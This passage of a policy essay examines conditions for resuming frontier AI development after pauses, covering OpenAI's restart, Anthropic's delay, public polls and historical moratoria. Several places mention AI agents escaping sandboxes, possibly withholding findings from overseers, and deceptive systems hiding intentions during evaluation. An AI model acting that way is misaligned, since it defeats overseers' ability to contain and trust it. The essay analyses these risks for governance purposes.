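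These measures concern how well OpenAI can contain a model, monitor it and switch it off. None of them shows that the model pursues what its developers intend. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" to prevent harm during research. It therefore relies heavily on security and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment with restricted access). It also trains frontier models without live internet access.

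So OpenAI restarted mainly because it trusted its containment more, and the alignment question that would justify a general halt remained open. Alignment evidence did play some part in its decisions that autumn, since the September guidelines include it and OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, three days before the restart, so they were probably not yet a complete test that the restart had to pass.

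Resuming development on the basis of containment can be reasonable. The biologists at Asilomar resumed their research on that basis while they still knew little about the hazards. If a misaligned model cannot reach anything outside its training environment, researchers can study it there and learn how to correct it, which a complete halt would prevent.

The argument is weaker for AI because a model can look for ways out, and a bacterium does not. OpenAI writes that the July breach showed it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and its containment failed again in September. Its claim covers only what agents could "trivially" do, not what they could do with more effort. The agents that tested the barriers were also existing models, while a training run is meant to produce a stronger one. If some of those agents were misaligned, they might not have reported everything they found.

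The restart also covered internal use, where safety depends less on containment. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, company messages and code. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and system-level controls as access grows. The earlier draft clauses require a second decision before a model is used. That decision should therefore cover use inside the company too, and it should rest on evidence about the model's own behaviour.

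METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and that they had not verified the company's fixes.

OpenAI describes its own overseers' role in these decisions only loosely. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026), by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, says that this committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. The committee would still have to use that power, and outsiders would need a public ruling with reasons to know whether it did more than accept management's view.

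### Anthropic's postponement of its next flagship

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a large dataset. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards following the laws he proposes.

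Unlike the summer pauses, this one was not triggered by an incident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic acted proactively, to hold itself to a higher standard. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

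Anthropic has used the pause to move staff to safety work and strengthen security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety-related work, and more than 100 others were following. The company had also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated clusters. It will not use any model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it.

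These preparations are useful, but they only measure effort. Moving 100 people to safety teams does not show that the next model will be aligned, and fixing 18,000 vulnerabilities does not show how many remain. To make the January decision testable, Anthropic could state beforehand which results would lead it to extend the delay. For example, it might extend the delay if its auditors find less than a specified share of the hidden aims in test models, or if its monitors catch less than a specified share of planted sabotage.

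The default also favours restarting, because pretraining goes ahead in January unless Anthropic decides that progress has fallen short. The postponement therefore works like a fixed-term halt that the company can renew. Under the burden of proof discussed earlier, the postponement would instead continue until Anthropic had shown that its safeguards were ready.

Amodei calls the six-week pause substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week pause would delay roughly as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have a year before. The actual effect is smaller because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that will recover some of the lost time.

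Amodei thinks a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded this one, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks another year or two would be very useful now because current models give researchers so much to study.

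In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz asks for a much better safety case. This is a fair objection to "we would stop" as a commitment, because outsiders cannot check the commitment without knowing what evidence would change Amodei's mind, and Anthropic's investors and staff have a great deal to lose if he changes it.

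### Who might judge the next restart

Both companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these organizations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. Goodfire will study models' internals, and a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing the claims in the argument tree above.

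Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

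These assessors could provide the independent challenge that a safety case needs. But assessing a claim is different from deciding whether to restart, and a company could publish a critical report and carry on anyway. Amodei would give that decision to public authorities. His proposed law would let a regulator set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reached them without matching safeguards.

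Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. Shared standards might reduce the competitive disadvantage for the company that pauses first. When OpenAI proposed limits on AI capabilities on 30 November, it gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as one reason for common rules, as Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Companies may need legal permission to agree on such rules, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions from competition law for cooperation on safety.

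OpenAI has said that standards could define high-quality evidence and set baselines for the rigour of safeguards, according to Business Today. A new authority could set such standards for safety cases, specifying which claims a developer must prove, who may write the dissenting report, and how many monitoring failures are allowed. Different companies would then have to meet the same requirements before restarting.

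It would be harder to trust the authority with the final ruling, because its founders would be the companies whose models it judged. That is a more direct conflict of interest than the one Chargaff saw at NIH. The companies would also share an interest in a standard they could all meet. A government could reduce the problem by using the authority's technical standards but appointing a separate review body, with no financial stake in the result, to hear the challenge and rule on it.

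## Requiring scientific consensus and public consent

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would require much wider agreement than a decision by an appointed review body. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". When Mowshowitz described it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 32,214 people had signed, including him. He reads it as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, so ordinary AI development could continue.

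Both conditions are necessary, and neither obliges anyone to lift the prohibition. Read literally, "will be done" requires scientists to predict how the developers will behave as well as how the system will. They might agree that a safe design exists and still doubt that a company in a race would use it. A drafter who wants only a technical judgment should write "can be done" and deal with developers' conduct separately.

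The Statement applies only to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release Hardin wrote for the launch uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks", which would prohibit more systems. The Statement gives no measure of consensus or buy-in.

### Which experts, and which question

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about what the field believes. Scher and colleagues claim a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. They rely partly on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

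*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

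These results are compatible. A researcher can worry most about fraud and still give extinction a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, about a third of all respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. But neither survey asked whether developers would build superintelligence safely, which is the question on which the Statement requires consensus. Since so many researchers gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance, most would probably not have said yes.

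Experts' answers about safety also depend on the scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe involving AI was about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Experts asked about safety in general might each imagine a different pace of progress. A review body should therefore ask them about a named project and specify the model's size and safeguards.

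The choice of experts could decide the result. Alignment specialists know the arguments best, but many entered the field because they were already worried. Company engineers know the newest systems but have a financial stake in them. University researchers are more independent, but someone who works on medical images may never have studied alignment. In Bryson Gillette's national poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of respondents working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. The sample of 2,000 adults probably included few such workers, but a panel of them could reach a very different consensus from a panel of alignment researchers.

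Technical expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares three groups' predictions of when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert predicted 2030, the public predicted 2037, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, predicted 2028. A review body could score candidates on questions like this before appointing them.

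### A survey, a council or an assessment panel

A survey is cheap and hard to pack with supporters, but respondents answer within minutes and have no duty to read a safety case. Few people respond, either. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, so even if 90% of respondents had agreed on something, they would have been fewer than 4% of the people invited.

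O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because this treats them as having special insight into the future and hides their uncertainty. The leader of the 2023 survey replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Experts' reasons would be more useful for a resumption condition than their probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) moves toward this by measuring how convincing experts find particular accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

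An appointed council can read the whole safety case, question the developer and ask for more tests, but whoever appoints its members can largely determine its conclusion. To limit this influence, developers and their critics could each nominate candidates, and the review body could draw the council by lot from those neither side had rejected.

The third option is a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists assess published research and state their confidence in each main finding, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily disown it later. But delegates can also weaken the wording, and a full assessment takes years, during which several generations of AI models could appear. An AI panel would also need access to confidential information, which climate scientists rarely need, because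 much of the evidence about frontier models is confidential. The IPCC does not decide policy, so someone would still have to use the panel's findings to rule on whether development can resume.

A council seems the best of the three for judging a particular project. A survey could then show whether the council's view was far from the wider field's.

### How much dissent to allow

Suppose that 18 members of a 20-person council put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and two put it at 50%. Nine-tenths of the council agrees, and the median estimate is 1%, but the average is 5.9%, above the 3.5% limit used in earlier examples. With only one dissenter, the average would be just under the limit.

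| Estimates by 20 members | Median | Average | Average without the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 at 1%, two at 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| 19 at 1%, one at 50% | 1% | 3.45% | 1% |
| 19 at 1%, one at 100% | 1% | 5.95% | 1% |

If the council simply averages its members' estimates, one extreme member can block a restart. Leaving out the highest and lowest estimates prevents this while still counting two serious dissenters. Members could exaggerate their estimates to get their way, so the council should use these averages only to see when a small minority matters, and should base its ruling on that minority's reasons.

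A drafter could require 17 of the council's 20 members to approve and give the others a fixed period to describe how the system might fail and propose a test for it. The council would then have to publish the result or explain why it refused the test. This procedure works less well against the objection that the first failure would be fatal and that no safe test could reveal it, because the council can then only weigh the argument. Scher and colleagues hold roughly that view.

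Expert consensus can also be wrong, and it can err towards caution as well as recklessness. The fears that led biologists to pause recombinant DNA research, for example, now look exaggerated. Agreement is more convincing if the experts give their first estimates privately, before hearing one another's, and have not all relied on the same few papers.

Capture is a growing danger in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI research is rapidly moving into private companies, which could leave little room for open discussion between researchers and the public. If companies employ most of the experts and control access to the models, "scientific consensus" could come to mean the companies' own view. Supporters of a halt could capture the process too, for example by counting only alignment researchers as experts.

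### What Americans have told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the Statement. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of adults either wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI or wanted developers to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

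The 64% combines two groups with different implications for a restart. According to Bryson Gillette, which conducted the poll, 30% said "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once developers had shown it to be safe. Hardin's press release attributes the conditional view to the whole 64%. It also quotes Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes people who were unsure and others who would let companies proceed through normal business processes.

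Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI and considered arguments on both sides, so their answers were better informed than most. But 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% backed two policies that are hard to combine.

Other polls have asked about the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, published one in October 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported a similar share of all adults in February.

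Two more polls asked voters about stopping AI development. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe and an alternative, which it varied. In September, Bryson Gillette asked registered voters about companies building superintelligence, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

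| Poll | Dates | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never or not until proven safe; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | Ban until proven safe, or no regulation | 63%, 17% |
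| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | Ban until proven safe, or mandatory safety standards | 21%, 66% |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)) | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Bryson Gillette (Mousicos) | Late September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

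In an AI Policy Institute poll, support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. A government could claim a mandate for either a halt or regulated development, depending on which question it quoted.

A poll finding that people think AI is developing too fast does not show whether they would consent to resuming development after a halt. People who hold that view may want a halt, stricter rules, protection for jobs or just a slower pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from mid-September 2026, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents answered while companies were still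 building stronger models. During a halt, frontier development would no longer be too fast, and people would be judging a specific plan to restart.

### Polls, votes and citizens' assemblies

Someone drafting a condition could have pollsters ask the public about that plan. A poll is quick, and a government can repeat it to see whether opinion is stable. But respondents bear no responsibility for the result and may never have thought about the subject. A required majority also needs an allowance for sampling error. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so a similar poll should have to show about 63% support to meet a 60% requirement.

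A legislative vote has legal force, and legislators can question witnesses and amend the plan. The vote might still fall short of "strong public buy-in", since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main American party to do a good job on AI.

In a referendum, everyone can vote on the same specific proposal, and a clear result is hard to dispute. However, the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and companies could spend heavily on a campaign. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it build AGI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

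In a citizens' assembly, a small group of residents, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence and deliberates before making a recommendation. This is the best way to find out what people would think if they had time to study the plan to resume development. But the rest of the public will not have heard the same evidence and may reject the recommendation. An assembly followed by a legislative vote would provide both informed judgment and legal authority.

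All these methods work within one country. One signatory of the Statement argues in *the perpetual technological cage* that consensus should be global, because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. The moral argument is strong, but in practice the most anyone could probably obtain is agreement among governments, some of which do not answer to voters.

### The gene-editing summits

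Scientists have tried a similar pair of conditions before. In December 2015, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. David Baltimore, who had signed the recombinant DNA letter in 1974, chaired the organising committee. The hardest question was germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations can inherit.

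The organisers concluded that using germline editing to create a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue, and the organisers wanted the position revisited regularly. But they did not say whose agreement counted, how to measure it or who would announce that it existed.

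The second condition soon weakened. In 2017, a committee of the American academies concluded that trials for serious diseases might be permissible under strict criteria. It asked for continuing public participation but did not require consensus.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The summit's organisers condemned his work and said the risks were still too great for trials, but they also said it was time to define a responsible pathway towards them. Their requirements included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and attention to effects on society, but not broad societal consensus.

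Nobody had shown that there was a consensus on changing human inheritance, and the condition that required one had never been formally withdrawn. There was no way to measure consensus and nobody to judge whether it had been reached, so later committees could write different requirements. In the committees' defence, the new requirements were easier to check, and a worldwide consensus may be impossible.

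In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical germline editing. They suggested that no such use be allowed for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, published its assessment and had broad societal consensus at home. This version identified whose consensus counted, but each government would still judge whether it had been reached. The argument over germline editing was still unsettled in 2025, a decade after the first summit, when three organisations in the field of cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

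### The Cambridge citizen board

A public body in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reached a clear decision in about half a year. In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed the plan, and some Harvard biologists thought the work dangerous. The city council held public hearings and asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause experiments at the P3 level and above for three months, and later extended the pause.

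The city then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its eight members were residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. They spent months learning the subject, visited laboratories and had scientists from both sides debate before them.

In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. Every P3 experiment would have to use at least an EK2 host and vector, even where NIH required less. The universities' safety committees would include a community representative, laboratories would check whether organisms survived in their workers, and a new city committee would oversee the work. The council passed a local law based on these recommendations the following month.

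The board succeeded partly because the council gave it a narrow question. It had to advise on one kind of laboratory in one city, and it could recommend conditions instead of a simple yes or no. Scientists on both sides were willing to explain their case in public. Elected councillors made the final decision, so nobody had to treat eight residents as representing the whole city.

An assembly on AI could copy most of this, but its members would have a harder job. The Cambridge board had national rules to build on and dealt with organisms that scientists already understood fairly well. An AI assembly would hear experts disagree about whether anyone can test for the main danger. Its members should not have to settle that dispute, but they could still judge whether the developers had answered their critics and how much risk the public should bear.

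### Dean Ball's objections and Tegmark's reply

The best-known criticism of the Statement came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the Statement counterproductive because any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. Ball argued that someone would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible unless there was global coordination, which would give a global organisation essentially unchecked power.

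Tegmark replied that people can rightly demand a rule before they have worked out every detail, as campaigners did when they called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended vague statements, arguing that people can first show they care about a problem and then write specific plans.

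Tegmark is right about a campaign statement, but a treaty based on the Statement would have to define consensus and buy-in. In his example of child labour, inspectors could not enforce a law until legislators had set an age and listed the forbidden jobs. The choice Ball presents between a race and unchecked power is too narrow, because states already restrict dangerous technologies without giving one organisation control over everything.

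Ball objected most to the part of the Statement that allows the prohibition to end. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but that he could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball's worry has some force, because if scientists need to study a superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe, and nobody may build one before they agree, they can never reach consensus.

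Engineers often agree that a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, because they have a reliable theory of structures. AI researchers might be able to do the same if they develop a theory of how models generalise. Until then, a drafter could ask for consensus on a smaller question, such as whether a somewhat larger model is safe to train and test under specified containment. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would ask instead for an acceptably low risk. Experts could then agree that this condition is met even if some doubts remain.

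A different objection to requiring public consent came from a reader of Mowshowitz's post, who asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met both criteria. Probably few did in advance, and a majority that can veto every new technology would block many useful ones. But several leaders of AI companies, unlike the inventors of the printing press, have warned that their own products might cause human extinction. Society can reasonably require public consent for a risk that nobody can opt out of without requiring it for every invention.

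The required share still matters. If the 30% of Americans who answered "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll held to that view, a simple majority would need support from 71% of everyone else. A two-thirds majority would need 95% of them, and a three-quarters majority would be impossible. A drafter who means a simple majority should say so, because opponents could take "strong" to mean a share that no amount of safety evidence would produce.

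## Whether a conditional halt becomes a permanent ban

Some conditions in current proposals may be impossible to meet. Critics of a pause expect a halt to continue even after a reasonable condition is met, as some temporary bans on other activities have. Officials also sometimes lift a halt before anyone has met its conditions.

### The critics' argument

The argument has five steps.

1. A conditional halt stays in force until someone establishes that its condition holds.
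2. The condition is too vague to judge, or researchers could meet it only by doing the work that the halt forbids.
3. People who are content with the halt can block a decision to end it.
4. Investors meanwhile move their money and researchers take up other work, so fewer people ask for a restart or could carry one out.
5. The halt therefore never ends.

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress and its economic effects, argued in 2023 that a conditional halt could become permanent. He thought that if companies had to prove a new system safe, they might need decades or even centuries, because a deceptive system could hide its intentions under close examination. People who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were could also keep the pause going. He also expected the pause to reinforce itself. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so a restart could bring a sudden jump in capability,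 known as an overhang. A longer pause would make the jump larger, which would give governments more reason to delay the restart.

Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no predictable end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Such a halt could still end eventually, and he did not find a permanent one particularly plausible.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* is an essay that wolajacy (2026) posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay. wolajacy attributes AI progress to better chips in the long run and rising investment in the short run. Because investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, wolajacy argues, a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers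 never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

### Conditions that need the forbidden work

PauseAI shares the worry that AI development could become taboo and that people would then lose its benefits. To prevent this, it proposes stating clearly when development should resume and halting only the largest general models. That does not help if its condition for resuming, provably safe AI, turns out to be impossible to meet. The group's exception for approved training runs is a better reply, because it would permit some of the work that the halt otherwise forbids.

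Supporters of a pause also expect it to take a long time. The 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, whose author would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause, warns that even decades of hard work might not be enough to prepare. A halt that long could be justified and still look permanent to anyone living through it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is suitably safe. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He would apply safety standards at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them, rather than impose one long pause followed by unrestricted development. A developer would then need evidence only about the next model, and could gather much of it from the previous one. This answers the circularity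 objection fairly well, unless the next step is itself the dangerous one.

Carlsmith also warns against very high bars for lifting a halt, such as formal proof or near-total consensus, because people face other dangers while they wait. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence removed both, further delay would be worthwhile only while it lowered the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year.

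In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years. After about seven years, the remaining risk is about 7% and falls by less than one percentage point a year. After about 24 years, it is about 0.7% and falls by less than 0.1 points a year. On Carlsmith's reasoning, the halt should end between those dates, depending largely on how much weight future generations get. A condition that required proof would extend the halt past both dates unless somebody had found a proof by then.

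Approving a restart is harder between rival countries. Inside one country, a regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets. An international body would employ people from several countries, and the United States might expect anything it submitted to reach China immediately. Carlsmith thinks this could be a serious barrier to cooperation. Critics have made little use of the related argument that two governments could both want to restart and still be unable to agree on who may inspect the evidence.

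### People who are content with the halt

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, sees little danger of a halt becoming permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that people are unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as AI is supposed to be. She also thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. In her view, critics who would forgo a halt for fear of never restarting assume that future people will be much less able to act than people are today.

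She is right that the promise of great wealth would keep up the pressure to restart. But people who remember a technology can still lack the votes to bring it back. Suppose each of two governments has a 30% chance of agreeing to a restart each year, independently of the other and of earlier years. If either could end the halt alone under its own rules, a particular government would take about three years on average to agree. If both had to agree in the same year, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, a restart would take about 11 years on average.

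A halt also becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because fewer people would work on them, with less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could maintain a halt for a few years, but even with this slowdown he doubts that it could do so for decades.

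Barnett thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state. If he and Carlsmith are right, a halt that nobody can legally lift is more likely to break down than to last forever. A breakdown would be worse for everyone involved than an orderly restart, because whoever broke the halt would not have passed any safety test.

### If investors and researchers leave

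A loss of funding would weaken the lobby for lifting a legal halt and slow a restart once governments allowed one, but it would not keep the halt in force.

Falling hardware costs weaken this part of the argument. PauseAI notes that the computing power a given sum buys has doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a training run that needs $1 billion of hardware at the start of a halt would need about $62 million ten years later, so a much smaller industry could afford the run. PauseAI regards cheaper hardware as a danger and wants to pause relevant chip improvements too. If governments did that, a restart would cost about as much as before, and wolajacy's worry would be more justified.

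Companies can also keep their researchers during a pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies to a post by Scott Alexander against companies pausing alone. Irving defends a pause in which a company moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Anthropic did something similar when it moved engineers to safety work. Reassigning staff keeps a team together for months, and income from existing models could pay for it. But investors who paid for ever larger models might not wait through a ten-year halt.

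The loss of money and skills therefore seems the weakest reason to expect a halt to become permanent. The decision to resume could stay blocked for much longer, and there are precedents for this.

### Five earlier halts

Two of Barnett's examples support his argument less well than he suggests. He lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that became a lasting ban through the 1963 treaty. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed, so the moratorium had already collapsed when they signed the treaty. He also cites Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which turned into a plan to close every nuclear plant. But parliament voted for the closures, so the halt did not continue merely because nobody acted.

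The five cases below differ in who imposed the halt and in what would end it.

| Halt | Stated condition | Was it met? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | A scientific assessment by 1990, after which governments would consider new catch limits | Largely, and late | Still in force |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Federal approval of a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste | No | Still in force in 2025 |
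| H5N1 flu transmission research, 2012–13 | 60 days for discussion and new rules | In some countries | Researchers ended it after a year, except where rules were missing |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | A federal policy on which projects to fund | Yes | Replaced by case-by-case review |
| Space Shuttle flights, 2003–05 | 15 recommendations to complete before the next launch | 12 fully, three not | NASA flew, then stopped again for nearly a year |

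### Whaling after the scientists had finished

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits for whales, voted to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. One of the main arguments was that scientists knew too little about whale numbers to set safe limits, so this too was a halt over missing assurance. The commission promised to carry out a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits then, but it was not obliged to adopt any.

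The commission's scientists then designed a procedure for setting catches. It uses past catches and estimates of current numbers, and allows no hunting of a population below 54% of its original size. They tested it in simulations of 100 years of whaling, including some with badly wrong data. The procedure was excellent by the standards of a resumption condition. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest.

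The commission adopted it in 1994 but would not use it until governments had also agreed on inspection. This condition was reasonable, because Russian scientists had just revealed that Soviet fleets had falsified their catch records for decades. The inspection talks continued until the mid-2000s and ended without agreement. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling no matter what the evidence showed about whale populations.

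Ending the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the voting members can keep it in place. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have reopened commercial whaling. It lost by 41 votes to 27, and so would have failed even under simple majority rule. Japan left the commission the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had been whaling under a formal objection since 1993.

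People who think killing whales is wrong will not call this a failure, but governments that accepted the halt as a way to get better science had reason to feel misled, and the most determined of them stopped complying. The same could happen to an AI treaty if some members joined to wait for evidence while others had already decided never to restart.

### A condition that applicants could not meet

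A 1976 California law bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the responsible federal agency has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The commission concluded in 1978 that no such method existed, and by 2025 it had not changed its finding. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site of a national waste repository, but Nevada fought the plan and the federal government stopped work on it around 2010.

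The condition is fairly precise, and the commission applied it honestly, but a company that wanted to build a plant could do nothing to satisfy it. Meeting it depended on the federal government, and opponents in another state could help prevent that. Even a favourable finding would not have been final, because either house of the state legislature could have overturned it.

By 2022, nuclear waste was evidently not the main concern of California's legislators. That year they voted to keep the state's last nuclear plant running for longer, which produces more waste, but left the ban on new plants in place. One can still argue that the ban has not outlasted its reason, since the waste has nowhere to go.

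A country can also stop building nuclear plants without banning them. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander uses American nuclear regulation to argue that strict rules usually prevent both bad things and good ones. Dozens of reactors entered service after 1975, so he overstates the case when he claims that regulators allowed no plants to be built between 1975 and 2023. But utilities almost stopped ordering new ones, partly because of rising costs and weak demand. A government could similarly end an AI halt formally but leave approval so slow and expensive that nobody applied.

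### Two pauses in virus research

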